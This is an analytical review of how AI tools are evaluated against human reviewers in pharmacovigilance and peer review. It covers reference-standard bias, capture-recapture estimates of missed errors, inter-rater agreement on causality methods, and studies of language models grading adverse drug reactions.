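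Incorporation can favour human reviewers too. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, compared reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score ranked the accepted one higher 82% of the time, and the average AI score did so 71% of the time. But the process that produced the decisions used these reviews, about four-fifths of which people had written or helped to write, so the comparison may favour the human scores. Baumann and colleagues also found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but at only 0.15 with people's, a result that doesn't depend on the decisions.

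Whether assistance appears to help can depend on the labels used to score accuracy. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students judge 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, with and without a classifier. Assistance raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when answers were scored against the labels of the public image collection, which had also supplied the classifier's training labels. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images without seeing those labels or the classifier's answers, and the panel judged 23 of the 50 indeterminate. Against the panel's grades for the other 27 images, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that the main analysis could not distinguish from chance.

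Much of the original gain came from the indeterminate images, where seeing the classifier's answer moved 116 decisions towards the collection's label and 26 away from it. On the 27 clear images, the gain was similarly small when measured against the collection's own labels, so much of the contrast comes from which images were counted. The panel's labels aren't definitive either, since agreement among its members on the yes-or-no question had a κ of only 0.38 before they conferred. Baltay and colleagues claim only that the conclusion was unstable between two expert standards, which seems the most their data can support.

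Researchers often have no reference standard independent of the material the tool reads. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* reviewed 44 studies of software that detects inflammation at the tip of a tooth's root. Only eight used a reference standard independent of the image the software had read, and 33 used a person's reading of the same image. In one study of human jaws that the review cites, people reading a single X-ray film found 16% of the disease that microscopic examination of the tissue revealed. A tool that matched those readings would score 100% against them but miss about five in six lesions.

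### Reports that nobody reads

Suppose a tool sorts 10,000 reports, of which 100 are serious. It flags 500, including 80 of the serious ones. If reviewers read only the flagged reports and judge each one correctly, they find 80 serious reports and dismiss 420 false alarms.

The positive predictive value of 16% is correct, because reviewers read every report the tool flagged. Measured sensitivity is 100%, but the true figure is 80%. The tool flagged only 80 of the 100 serious reports, and the department doesn't know about the other 20 because they were archived as non-serious and counted as correct. Specificity is 95.8% with or without this error. The department's records would be the same if the tool had missed 200 serious reports instead of 20.

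*Auditing the Judge* (2026), which deals with choosing which language-model answers people should check, gives a formula for the error rate among unread items. In terms of this example it is

serious reports among the unread = π(1 − S) / (1 − b)

where π is the share of all reports that are serious, S is the tool's sensitivity and b is the share that people read. Here the result is 0.01 × 0.2 / 0.95 = 0.21%, or 20 in 9,500. Once π and b are fixed, S determines the result, so a vendor who quotes a high sensitivity and a low rate of missed cases from the same test has given one piece of evidence twice. The rate also depends heavily on π. If 300 of the 10,000 reports were serious and the tool again flagged 500 and caught 80% of the serious ones, 60 would go unread instead of 20.

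Although the rate is only 0.21%, those 20 reports are a fifth of all the serious ones, and they are hard to find because they are so rare. A department that doubled its reading by adding 500 randomly chosen unflagged reports would find one of the 20 on average, and about a third of the time it would find none. It would have to read about 1,300 unflagged reports to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

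Checking only disagreements leaves a smaller version of the same problem, because errors shared by the tool and the reviewer go uncounted. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* tested a tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. Where the tool and the radiology report agreed, their shared answer became the reference standard without further review. Experts re-read only the scans on which the two differed, and they could see the tool's output while re-reading.

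Suppose that 100 scans in such a study show a clot, that the tool and the report each find 90 of them, and that the experts always settle disagreements correctly. If both miss a clot, the standard counts the scan as healthy, so the tool's measured sensitivity rises with the number of misses they share. If their misses are unrelated, they share one, and the measured sensitivity is 90 out of 99, or 91%. If they share six of their ten misses, it is 90 out of 94, or 96%.

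### Estimating the errors that remain

Ecologists estimate how many animals live in an area by marking the ones they catch and counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists use this capture–recapture method to estimate missed deaths and infections from two overlapping lists. It can also estimate missed errors. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes how to apply it to two inspectors, using only the number of defects each found alone and the number both found.

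If one reviewer finds n₁ errors, another finds n₂, and m of them are the same, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ / m

The estimate assumes that the second reviewer's success rate on the errors the first one found, m/n₁, is also her success rate on all the errors. If a batch of reports contains 100 errors and each reviewer finds 60, with 36 found by both, the estimate is 60 × 60 / 36 = 100, which is correct. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines*, which compared official and church records of deaths, gives a formula for the missing cases alone: the number found only by the first source times the number found only by the second, divided by the number found by both. In the example, this gives 24 × 24 / 36 = 16 errors that neither reviewer found.

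Now suppose both reviewers use the same tool, which highlights 60 of the 100 errors. Each finds about 91% of the highlighted errors and 14% of the rest. Each reviewer still finds 60 errors, but about 50 of these are now found by both. The estimated total falls to 60 × 60 / 50 = 72. Together the reviewers have found 70 different errors, so only two seem to remain, when 30 actually do.

The shared blind spot also narrows the confidence interval. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses a version of the formula adjusted for small samples. With an overlap of 36, this version gives a total of 100 and a 95% interval from about 87 to 112. With an overlap of 50, it gives 72 and an interval from 69 to 75. The second estimate is too low but looks more precise, so the department would have good reason to stop looking.

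The Dutch paper lists four conditions for the method: the population must be closed, cases must be reliably matched between the lists, the lists must be independent of each other, and every case must have the same chance of appearing on a given list. In the example, neither reviewer saw the other's work, but the highlighting still violated these conditions because it made some errors far easier to find than others.

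A Norwegian study of deaths at work, *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, cites Tilling, and Hook and Regal before her, for the view that nobody can test independence or equal probability directly. According to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, assessing the dependence between two sources requires at least a third source.

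A third reviewer who uses the same tool will mostly find the same 70 errors again. A third reviewer who reads the reports without the tool, and finds 60 of the 100 errors whether or not the tool would have highlighted them, will find about 42 of the 70 known errors and 18 new ones. Treating the first two reviewers as a single source then gives an estimated total of 70 × 60 / 42 = 100 errors.

Planting errors removes the need to estimate the total number of errors, because whoever planted them knows it. It also shows whether two reviewers with the same detection rate catch the same errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics papers and compared which ones several AI reviewers caught. Correlations between different systems' catches ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, so reviewers with similar overall rates found visibly different sets of errors. The correlation was 0.48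 between a single language-model call and an agent with tools, both given the same structured prompt.

### When higher agreement is a real gain

Greater agreement is desirable when reviewers converge on a tool that is better than they are. For example, two physicians will agree more if both start finding tumours they used to miss. In the model, this holds if the tool is accurate enough. The table shows results for different levels of tool accuracy, with the copying rate kept at 70%.

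| | Each reviewer's accuracy | κ | Both wrong | Wrong answers among agreed reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 80% | 0.36 | 4% | 6% |
| Tool 60% accurate | 66% | 0.57 | 23% | 30% |
| Tool 80% accurate | 80% | 0.67 | 12% | 14% |
| Tool 95% accurate | 90.5% | 0.75 | 3% | 4% |

κ goes up in every case, including the one in which the tool makes both reviewers much worse. It can't separate a gain from a loss. Individual accuracy separates them, but it leaves out part of the cost to double review. A tool that is 90% accurate would make each reviewer better and would still raise the share of reports that both get wrong. That share returns to 4% only when the tool is about 94% accurate.

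Someone who has seen neither the tool's output nor the reviewers' answers should judge a random sample of the reports on which the reviewers agree. Based on the last column, she would expect to find about 28 wrong answers in a sample of 200 with the 80% tool and seven with the 95% tool, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Departments usually send only disagreements for further review, so they are unlikely to have such a sample.

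Some studies have evidence from outside the tool and find a gain. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026) had 13 physicians read 750 images with and without software that looks for eight abnormal findings. With the software, agreement rose from 0.26 to 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Measured against a standard set by separate experts, sensitivity rose from 54.2% to 88.5% and specificity from 80.7% to 87.9%, so most of the new agreement was on the right answer. Several of the researchers work for the software's maker, and a third of the images were abnormal, far more than in routine screening. The shared-tool problem also appeared, as physicians followed roughly three-quarters of the tool's errors, but those errors were rare enough that the benefits outweighed them.

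In *iSight* (2026), agreement between pathologists who graded tissue stains rose from a κ of 0.63 to 0.70 after they saw a tool's answers. The tool was more accurate than the pathologists were before or after they saw its answers, so moving towards it was sensible. Things are less clear in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), where people labelled events in videos. Agreement was 0.67 among those who started from AI suggestions and 0.62 among those who didn't. The paper concludes that the suggestions did not distort judgment, because both groups matched the consensus about equally well. But that consensus pooled all six annotators of each video, including those who had seen the suggestions.

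*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against the model. In its first experiment, 336 medical trainees judged whether nodules on 30 chest scans were cancerous. Surgery and laboratory examination had confirmed the cancers, and three years of follow-up had confirmed the benign nodules, so the reference standard did not depend on the tool. The tool was right on 25 of the 30 scans. Among trainees who had learned without the tool, using it during the task raised average accuracy from 67.8% to 75.5%.

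AI assistance also made the beginners' errors less alike. He and colleagues simulated committees of three and compared the accuracy of their majority votes with the accuracy expected if members' errors were independent. Unassisted committees fell 5.1 percentage points short of that expected accuracy, and assisted committees fell 2.3 points short. The shared-tool model predicts the opposite because its reviewers start out independent. These beginners already shared some mistakes, and the tool seems to have corrected more shared mistakes than it introduced.

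The improvement had a drawback that doesn't show up in accuracy or agreement. Trainees who used the tool only during the task raised fewer false alarms but missed more cancers, with sensitivity 8.3 percentage points lower than in the unassisted group. That could be a bad trade for a safety department, so the blind check should count missed serious cases separately.

Checking whether a tool and a reviewer fail on the same cases also requires a record of the reviewer's answer from before she saw the output. Amoei and colleagues propose sorting cases by whether both were right, only the clinician was wrong, only the model was wrong, or both were wrong. In their hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, clinicians err on 9.5% and the model on 7.5%. If these errors were independent, both would err on 0.71% of cases, but both err on 1.5%, about twice as many. The model would therefore catch fewer of the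 clinicians' mistakes than its accuracy suggests.

Showing that errors are independent takes far more cases than showing that they aren't. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected under independence. At the error rates in their example, a clinician and a model whose errors were independent would pass that test in only 3% of 1,000-case audits and 60% of 20,000-case audits. A department that can adjudicate only a few hundred cases can find out how often its agreed answers are wrong, but it can't expect to show that its reviewers and its tool make errors independently.

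## How often reviewers err and disagree without AI

A department can't tell what a tool has changed unless it knows how often its reviewers erred and disagreed before adopting it. Researchers have measured disagreement in causality assessment by giving the same cases to several experts and comparing their grades.

The simplest way to assess whether a drug caused an adverse reaction is for an expert to read the case, weigh everything in it and give an opinion. Pharmacologists call this global introspection. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) quotes a critic who called the method "neither reproducible, valid, nor accountable".

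The WHO-UMC system, from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, relies on expert judgment but limits the reviewer to six grades. Four are "certain", "probable", "possible" and "unlikely". The other two are for cases that need more information and cases that nobody can assess. The published guidance describes each grade but is deliberately not explicit, so the expert still decides how to weigh the evidence.

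The Naranjo questionnaire of 1981 replaces the overall judgment with ten questions. The reviewer answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" to each, and the answers carry points. A total of nine or more makes the link "definite", five to eight "probable", one to four "possible", and zero or less "doubtful".

### Agreement with each method

Mouton and colleagues used 48 drug–event pairs from patients admitted to four South African hospitals. The raters were a physician, two clinical pharmacists and a clinical pharmacologist, all with long experience in drug safety. For each case, two raters chosen at random used the WHO-UMC grades, and the other two used the Liverpool tool, a flowchart adapted from the Naranjo questionnaire. Raters using the WHO-UMC grades agreed exactly on 34 of the 48 cases (71%), while those using the Liverpool tool agreed exactly on 22 (46%).

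In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, seven investigators used the Naranjo questionnaire to grade the same 40 cases.

| Method | Raters | Cases | κ (95% interval) | Lowest and highest κ between two raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO-UMC grades | Four, two per case | 48 | 0.61 (0.43–0.80) | 0.33 and 1.0 |
| Liverpool flowchart | The same four, two per case | The same 48 | 0.27 (0.07–0.46) | 0.09 and 0.71 |
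| Naranjo questionnaire | Seven | 40 | 0.45 (0.35–0.54) | 0.27 and 0.86 |

Surprisingly, the flowchart did worse than judgment. Explicit questions should make people more consistent, and Naranjo's own 1981 paper reported that they did. The South African raters may have done worse with the flowchart because they had only a short training session on it, but years of practice in unaided judgment. They also worked from a standard printout of each case, which removed one source of disagreement. Reviewers who have to find the facts in an email or a hospital letter would probably agree less often.

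The choice of form also affects the answer. With the Naranjo questionnaire, the seven investigators called the link "definite" in 3% of their 280 assessments. With the Liverpool flowchart, they called it "definite" in 45% of their assessments of the same cases. In the South African study, both raters using WHO-UMC grades called three cases "definite", while both raters using the flowchart called the same three "probable", so at least one pair was wrong even though its raters agreed. Varallo, Planeta and colleagues (2017), in *Imputation of adverse drug reactions*, had to merge the differing terms of ten such algorithms into four grades before they could compare them on 44 hospital reports.

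Judging whether an adverse reaction was avoidable is no easier. In *Development of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Avoidability Assessment Tool*, six reviewers assessed 50 reactions, with an overall κ of 0.31.

### Why "possible" and "probable" divide experts

In the South African study, agreement with the WHO-UMC grades was 100% on "definite", though this came from only four cases. It was 76% on "unlikely", 60% on "possible" and 55% on "probable". The rates differ partly because "definite" is the top of the scale, so a reviewer can only grade those cases too low, but can grade a "probable" case too high or too low.

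The middle grades also depend on how much weight a reviewer gives to other explanations. Suppose the hospital measured low blood pressure in the woman from Porto, and her faintness stopped when she came off the tablet. The Naranjo questionnaire gives two points for the timing, one for the recovery and one for the blood-pressure reading. It subtracts a point if something else could have caused the reaction and adds two if nothing else could have. Given the same facts, a reviewer who suspects the antibiotic reaches a total of three, or "possible", while one who dismisses it reaches six, or "probable".

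Mouton and colleagues had their raters record their path through the flowchart. Raters agreed least on how likely it was that an underlying disease had caused the event. The physician and the clinical pharmacologist answered "low" 17 times out of 27, and the two pharmacists did so 7 times out of 28. Raters also had individual tendencies whichever method they used, with one leaning towards "probable", another towards "possible" and a third towards "unlikely".

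Seven of the 14 disagreements with the WHO-UMC grades were between "possible" and "unlikely", which is where many studies set the cutoff for counting a case as an adverse drug reaction. In *Performance of a trigger tool for detecting adverse drug reactions*, a geriatrician and a clinical pharmacist graded cases separately, and grades of "possible" or higher counted as adverse drug reactions. They discussed the cases they graded differently, and a third expert stepped in if they couldn't agree. This method produces one answer per case, but the final list doesn't show which answers were close calls.

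### What a reference standard can mean here

In *Trust but Verify* (2024), Ball, Talal and colleagues argued that the problem has a more basic cause than the forms. Ball and two co-authors work at the FDA, which had built software to help its safety reviewers with two tasks. The reviewers accepted the tool that found duplicate reports. Its developers had matched its features to the steps reviewers already followed, and a reviewer could check a suggested pair fairly easily.

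The reviewers did not accept the tool that graded causality. Ball and colleagues attribute much of this to having nothing to check the tool against. Textbooks give the general principles of causality assessment, but nobody has written down all the facts a reviewer uses and how they bear on one another. Reviewers also draw on knowledge from outside the report, such as how the drug works. When the tool and the reviewer disagree, there is no agreed procedure for determining which is wrong.

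Another explanation is possible. The FDA proposed using the tool to put the most promising reports first, but reviewers would still have had to assess every report in the series. The tool therefore offered them little even if its grades were right, and a better theory of causal reasoning would not have changed that.

The figures from the FDA do support the argument, however. In an earlier study there, three adjudicators graded reports on a five-point scale. The researchers then reduced the scale to two classes, with "certain", "probable" and "possible" in one and "unlikely" and "unassessable" in the other. All three adjudicators agreed on 61% of the reports. On the rest they must have split two to one, so that one of the three possible pairs agreed:

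average agreement between two adjudicators = 0.61 + 0.39 / 3 = 74%

With two classes, chance agreement is at least 50%, so Fleiss' κ was at most 0.48. Agreement is higher, at 81%, when the South African WHO-UMC grades are grouped the same way, perhaps because hospital records contain more information than the reports that reach a regulator.

An evaluator who scores a tool against one such adjudicator should therefore expect about 74% agreement if the tool is as good as the other two. A score of 95% would more likely mean that the tool matched her habits than that it was better at judging causation than her colleagues. A majority vote reduces the effect of one person's habits, but it can't correct a habit that most of the panel shares. Preparation, such as the pilot round in Ha and colleagues' study, can raise agreement, but some of the gain comes from adopting a common reading of the criteria,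 which may be wrong.

Some links between a drug and a harm are firm enough to serve as known answers. Ball and colleagues give the example of natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug. Experts blamed it for a rare brain infection after only a few cases, because the infection hardly ever occurs otherwise and the drug plausibly weakens immune defences. A test set made of such cases would have a sound reference standard, but it would consist mostly of cases that experts find easy, and would barely test how a tool handles "possible" and "probable" cases.

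Ball and colleagues recommend recording, in real time, the steps that safety reviewers actually take. An evaluator could use this record to distinguish two kinds of disagreement that look the same in a table of grades. One reviewer may have missed the antibiotic, which is an error, or both may have noticed it but given it different weight, in which case it is unclear whether either made an error.

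### Tasks with a known answer

Coding, seriousness and data entry have clearer right answers than causality, so a department could measure its error rate on them by having a second person reprocess a sample of reports from the source. But Ball and colleagues note that in many situations there is no baseline for human evaluation of case reports from which to set a minimum standard for AI. Their own evidence about duplicates consists of comments from FDA reviewers who tried the software and said it found duplicates they would have missed. The comments show that manual checking misses some duplicates, but not how many.

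The figures are firmer for peer review of medical papers, because researchers have planted errors in manuscripts and counted how many the reviewers found. In one trial described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), 221 reviewers for a general medical journal found an average of two of the eight planted weaknesses, and 16% found none.

In a larger experiment, published in the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine* in 2008, researchers took three reports of randomised trials and added nine major and five minor errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that 607 reviewers took part, and *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper. On average, they found about 2.6 to 3 of the nine major errors. Two such reviewers reading a paper separately would both miss about half of the major errors if their misses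 were unrelated, and more if they tended to find the same easy ones.

Haste doesn't seem to be the main cause. Reviewers spent nearly two hours on each manuscript in a *British Medical Journal* trial included in the meta-analysis *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. Training doesn't help much. The meta-analysis pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of reviews, although results varied widely between trials.

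Reviewers also differed from one another more than chance would explain. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of finding each major error, the number found would have a standard deviation of about 1.4. The actual standard deviation was 1.9 for the paper in which reviewers found an average of 2.6 major errors. Some reviewers were evidently better at finding errors than others, or searched for longer.

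These percentages don't transfer to safety departments, because a flaw in a trial's randomisation is harder to spot than an empty seriousness box, and journal reviewers are volunteers with no fixed checklist. The experiments do show that experts can read a document carefully and still miss most of its errors.

### The same manuscripts, read by language models

In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted a preprint, *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*. The team gave the 2008 manuscripts to 15 language models. According to the Polish technology site Geekweek, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the planted errors, and the weakest found more than half. The human reviewers found 27%.

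The models might have seen the 2008 papers in training, so the team also planted errors in 58 trials published in 2026, most of which came out after the models' training ended. Claude Opus 5.5 found 99% of those errors without internet access, so memory can't account for its score. Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, adds that two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored the reviews blind against a fixed answer key. Anthropic makes both of these models and Claude Opus 5.5, which is a reason to have people re-score a sample. But OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 94%, so any bias towards Anthropic's models would explain very little of the gap between models and people.

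The comparison with people is weaker than the comparison among models. Nobody had asked the reviewers in 2008 to list every error, so a reviewer who found one fatal flaw could reasonably recommend rejection and stop there. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told *Science* that the comparison was somewhat unfair because a language model continues checking for errors. The models also benefited from standards for trial reports that were not yet in general use in 2008.

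Instructions clearly can affect how many errors a reviewer finds. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning manuscripts and had two older open models review them. The models found 12.1% of the errors when simply asked for a review and 22.2% when one added sentence told them to verify the contents. If people responded as strongly, the human figure of 27% would rise to about 50%, still far below the best models. Reviewers stopping early also can't easily explain why 16% of those in the other trial found no planted weakness, unless they stopped at a flaw that was already in the paper. The 27% is best read as what an editor gets from a reviewer under ordinary instructions, which are also what a safety department's reviewers work under.

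The models also reported flaws in 14% to 29% of the control cases, where the team had planted none. The team counted these reports as false alarms because it treated every unaltered paper as sound, but some may have been correct. When the models flagged unaltered papers from leading medical journals, the most common reason was that the conclusions went further than the results.

Detection rates were lower in a test on papers from another field. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system found 71 of them, and all the systems together found 93. The seven missed errors were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

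Human checkers can be wrong where a tool is right. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, an AI agent and a human audit agreed on 86% of 340 statistical claims, and a third check of the disagreements found errors on both sides. An evaluator who had used the human audit as the reference standard would have counted all of the nearly 50 disagreements as the agent's errors.

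## Comparisons of AI tools with drug-safety experts

Most studies of language models on causality assessment have tested the tool alone. They measure its error rate against the answers of experts who graded the same reports, so the result depends on which reports the researchers chose and how the experts reached their answers.

### Following the steps and giving reasons

In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models for Causality Assessment of Individual Case Safety Reports*, Abate, Poncato and colleagues (2025) gave two general-purpose models, GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 150 US reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. The models had to follow the WHO's algorithm for vaccines, a flowchart that differs from the WHO-UMC grades. The assessor first checks for strong evidence of another cause. If there is none, the assessor asks whether the vaccine could cause such an event and,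 if so, whether this one happened within a plausible time. If it did, the verdict is "consistent" with a causal link. Other paths lead to "inconsistent", "indeterminate" or "unclassifiable".

One expert's answers served as the reference standard. On the median question, a second expert who had not seen them gave the same answer in 94% of cases, compared with 71% for GPT-3.5 and 53% for Gemini. Across the flowchart as a whole, GPT-3.5 took the right steps and gave answers like the first expert's in 34% of cases, and Gemini did so in 7%.

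Gemini's main problem was deriving a verdict from its own answers. Its reasoning about other causes matched the expert's in 93% of cases, compared with 87% for GPT-3.5, but its verdict contradicted its answers in 70 of the 150 cases. In 65 of those, it had rated the timing as plausible, which should have led to "consistent", but its verdict was different. GPT-3.5's verdict contradicted its answers in 12 cases. A few lines of ordinary code could derive the verdict from the answers and remove this kind of error. Gaps in knowledge are harder to fix. Gemini did not identify heart inflammation as an established effect of the vaccines in 13.3% of cases, compared with 6.7% for GPT-3.5.

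GPT-3.5 also did better on short reports. The median event description was 225 characters long in the cases it handled correctly and 361 in the others.

Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment*, tested small models trained on medical text. They used 150 reports, mostly from FAERS, the FDA's database of side-effect reports, and scored the models' answers, reasoning and final class separately. The best combination was Medicine LLaMA-3, an eight-billion-parameter model, with the Naranjo questionnaire. It put 63.3% of the reports in the same final class as the experts, but matched their exact total score in only 36 of the 150. A class such as "possible" covers totals from one to four, so a wrong answer to one question often leaves the class unchanged.

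To score the reasoning, an assessor checked whether a model had cited the same clinical evidence as the experts. When another model, MedLLaMA, used a WHO algorithm, it cited the same evidence in only 1% to 3% of cases, depending on the question, but its final classification was correct in about a quarter of cases. A reviewer who saw only the classification couldn't tell whether a correct answer came from sound reasoning or chance.

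The study also sorted the models' errors into five types: drifting from the instructions, repeating the prompt as an answer, omitting the justification, producing made-up or inconsistent instructions, and conversing with itself. The best combination was free of such errors in 72% to 74% of cases on each question. Its most common errors were repeating the prompt and omitting the justification. Heckmann and colleagues note that a model that repeats the prompt may get the right score by mimicry. The models also tended to give definite answers where the experts had put "unknown".

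The paper claims that biomedical models nearly doubled the agreement reported for general-purpose ones, from Abate and colleagues' 34% to 64%. But the 34% is the share of cases in which GPT-3.5 got the whole flowchart right, while the 64% counts only the final class. When Medicine LLaMA-3 used the WHO algorithm instead of the questionnaire, even its final class matched in only 23.3% of cases. (The paper calls this algorithm WHO-UMC but describes the vaccine flowchart.)

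### When most answers are the same

In *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2, a much more capable general-purpose model, the Naranjo questionnaire and 723 FAERS reports.

In *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026) divided the work on the questionnaire among four AI agents, each a language model. One searched the medical literature, one checked the drug's label, one sorted events into signs and symptoms, and one weighed the facts of the case. They tested this system, MARCA, on 215 FAERS reports containing 1,562 drug–event pairs.

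| Naranjo question | GPT-5.2: agreement | GPT-5.2: κ | MARCA: agreement | MARCA: κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the event follow the drug? | 63.6% | 0.01 | 96.8% | 0.49 |
| Could something else have caused it? | 74.1% | 0.18 | 85.4% | 0.27 |
| Did objective evidence confirm it? | 65.4% | 0.22 | 96.8% | 0.92 |

Both systems also scored 100% on several questions where every answer was zero. FAERS reports rarely contain a drug concentration or a history of earlier reactions, so there was little opportunity for error.

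On timing, the experts gave GPT-5.2's reports zero points 99% of the time because the treatment dates were missing. GPT-5.2 often inferred the order of events from the context and gave two points. This is partly a disagreement over convention, since someone who reports a reaction to a drug usually implies that the drug came first. The timing points raised GPT-5.2's totals, while its stricter scoring of objective evidence lowered them. The average totals were close, at 2.88 for GPT-5.2 and 2.51 for the experts, but the correlation between the two sets of totals was only 0.08, so a reviewer could predict almost nothing about the experts' total for a report from GPT-5.2's.

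In a sample of 100 reports, GPT-5.2 matched the experts' final classification in 45%. The published breakdown implies that the experts had graded 65 of these reports "possible" and 35 "doubtful", so a program that always answered "possible" would have matched them in 65%.

Heckmann and colleagues then raised the figure to 72% by adjusting the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its answers vary. No single temperature worked best, so they searched for a good setting for each case, using a score that compared the model's answers and reasoning with the experts'. A department can't do this with a new report, which has no expert answer to compare against, so the 45% is the better guide to how this set-up would perform in use.

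MARCA's final class matched the experts' for 79.4% of pairs. Always answering "doubtful" would have matched 55.5%, so the system clearly added information, but it is hard to say how much because the comparison wasn't independent. A junior assessor drafted the reference scores, and a senior expert reviewed them. MARCA's agents produced rationales rather than scores, and apparently the same junior assessor read these and assigned MARCA's scores. This overlap may explain some of the agreement.

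The κ of 0.92 for objective evidence is also based on an easier question than the one in the questionnaire. The agent decided from the event's name alone whether a clinician could observe or measure it, so it would count low blood pressure as objective even if nobody had measured it.

One report supplied 371 of the 1,562 pairs. If MARCA matched the experts on all of those, it would have matched them on only 73% of the rest. Lopez and colleagues warn that reports supplying many pairs may have had too much influence on the result.

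Lopez and colleagues also tested whether it helped to show the model similar cases that experts had already scored. Agreement on objective evidence rose from 18.3% to 100% in 60 pairs. However, they had chosen these pairs because the model's first attempt disagreed with the experts on at least one question, so the second attempt had far more room to improve than to get worse. The example cases came from the same evaluation set, although the system never retrieved the report under assessment. The researchers don't treat the gain as proof that retrieval works.

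### The middle grade, and repeated answers

Ha and colleagues tested four models with six prompting methods each. Every combination graded the 337 drug–event pairs from 55 FAERS reports five times. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy, 80.4%, with a method that compares several lines of reasoning and keeps the most common answer. Its lead over a plain prompt was modest, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Because this combination was picked as the best of 24 on these cases, its accuracy would probably be slightly lower on new ones.

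The model's F1 for "possible" was 0.29. Experts graded 39 pairs "possible". In an average run, the model gave about 11 of them the same grade, raised 12 to "probable" and lowered 16 to "unlikely". Ha and colleagues suggest using models for initial sorting and having experts carefully review the cases that a model grades "possible". That rule would miss about 28 of the 39 pairs that experts considered "possible", because the model would grade them differently.

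The label "unlikely" is even riskier if reviewers don't recheck the pairs that receive it. In an average run, the model gave it to about 208 pairs, and the experts had graded about 23 of those higher.

Ha and colleagues conclude that the models vary about as much as experts do, but they compare two different kinds of agreement. The models' Fleiss' κ of up to 0.915 measures how consistently a model graded the same pairs over five runs, while the experts' 0.762 measures agreement among three people. A comparable figure for experts would come from one expert grading the same pairs five times. Consistency also doesn't show that the grades are correct, since a program that graded every pair "unlikely" would be perfectly consistent.

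With its best prompt, GPT-5.4 was more consistent than Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.884 against 0.758) but slightly less accurate (68.6% against 70.4%).

### A literature screen that made no mistakes

In August 2026, Glaser, Raghu and colleagues at the drug company GSK published *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications*. They gave an unnamed commercial language model 89 scientific articles that a specialist had already assessed by hand. The model correctly decided in every case whether the abstract contained a reportable adverse event or information about pregnancy, and whether the full text contained a possible safety signal.

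The sample is too small for the 100% sensitivity to be reliable. Only 25 abstracts contained an adverse event, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 87% to 100%. Only seven articles contained pregnancy information, and the interval for those runs from 65% to 100%. The team wrote its own prompts and describes no separate set of articles for refining them. If they adjusted the prompts on these same 89 articles, the 100% figure is also likely to be too high.

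The model also summarised the articles, and Glaser and colleagues judged 84 of the 89 full-text summaries accurate and complete. The other five failed because the software had trouble extracting text from complicated tables. Trial reports often list side effects in such tables, so these errors can remove the information a safety reviewer most needs. Glaser and colleagues nevertheless see an opportunity to move away from human review of every article over time.

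*From Text to Signal* (2026), a conference abstract on AI agents that find suspected drugs in the literature, describes errors that a small test can miss. The agents sometimes returned a combination such as ipilimumab/nivolumab as one drug instead of two. They also left out suspected drugs when the link to the side effect was only implied or uncertain. The abstract concludes that such agents are reliable, but these omissions would matter for a new side effect, because early reports tend to be tentative.

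### How the cases, answers and models differ

| Study | Material | Who set the right answers | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abate and colleagues | 150 vaccine reports | One expert | GPT-3.5-turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Heckmann and colleagues (biomedical models) | 150 reports | Two experts, who agreed on everything | Three small medical models |
| Heckmann and colleagues (GPT-5.2) | 723 reports | Three master's students and a company physician, by consensus | GPT-5.2 |
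| Lopez and colleagues | 215 reports | A junior assessor, reviewed by a senior expert | Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Ha and colleagues | 55 reports | Majority of three experts working separately | GPT-5.4 and 5.4 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash |
| Glaser and colleagues | 89 articles | One specialist | Unnamed commercial model |

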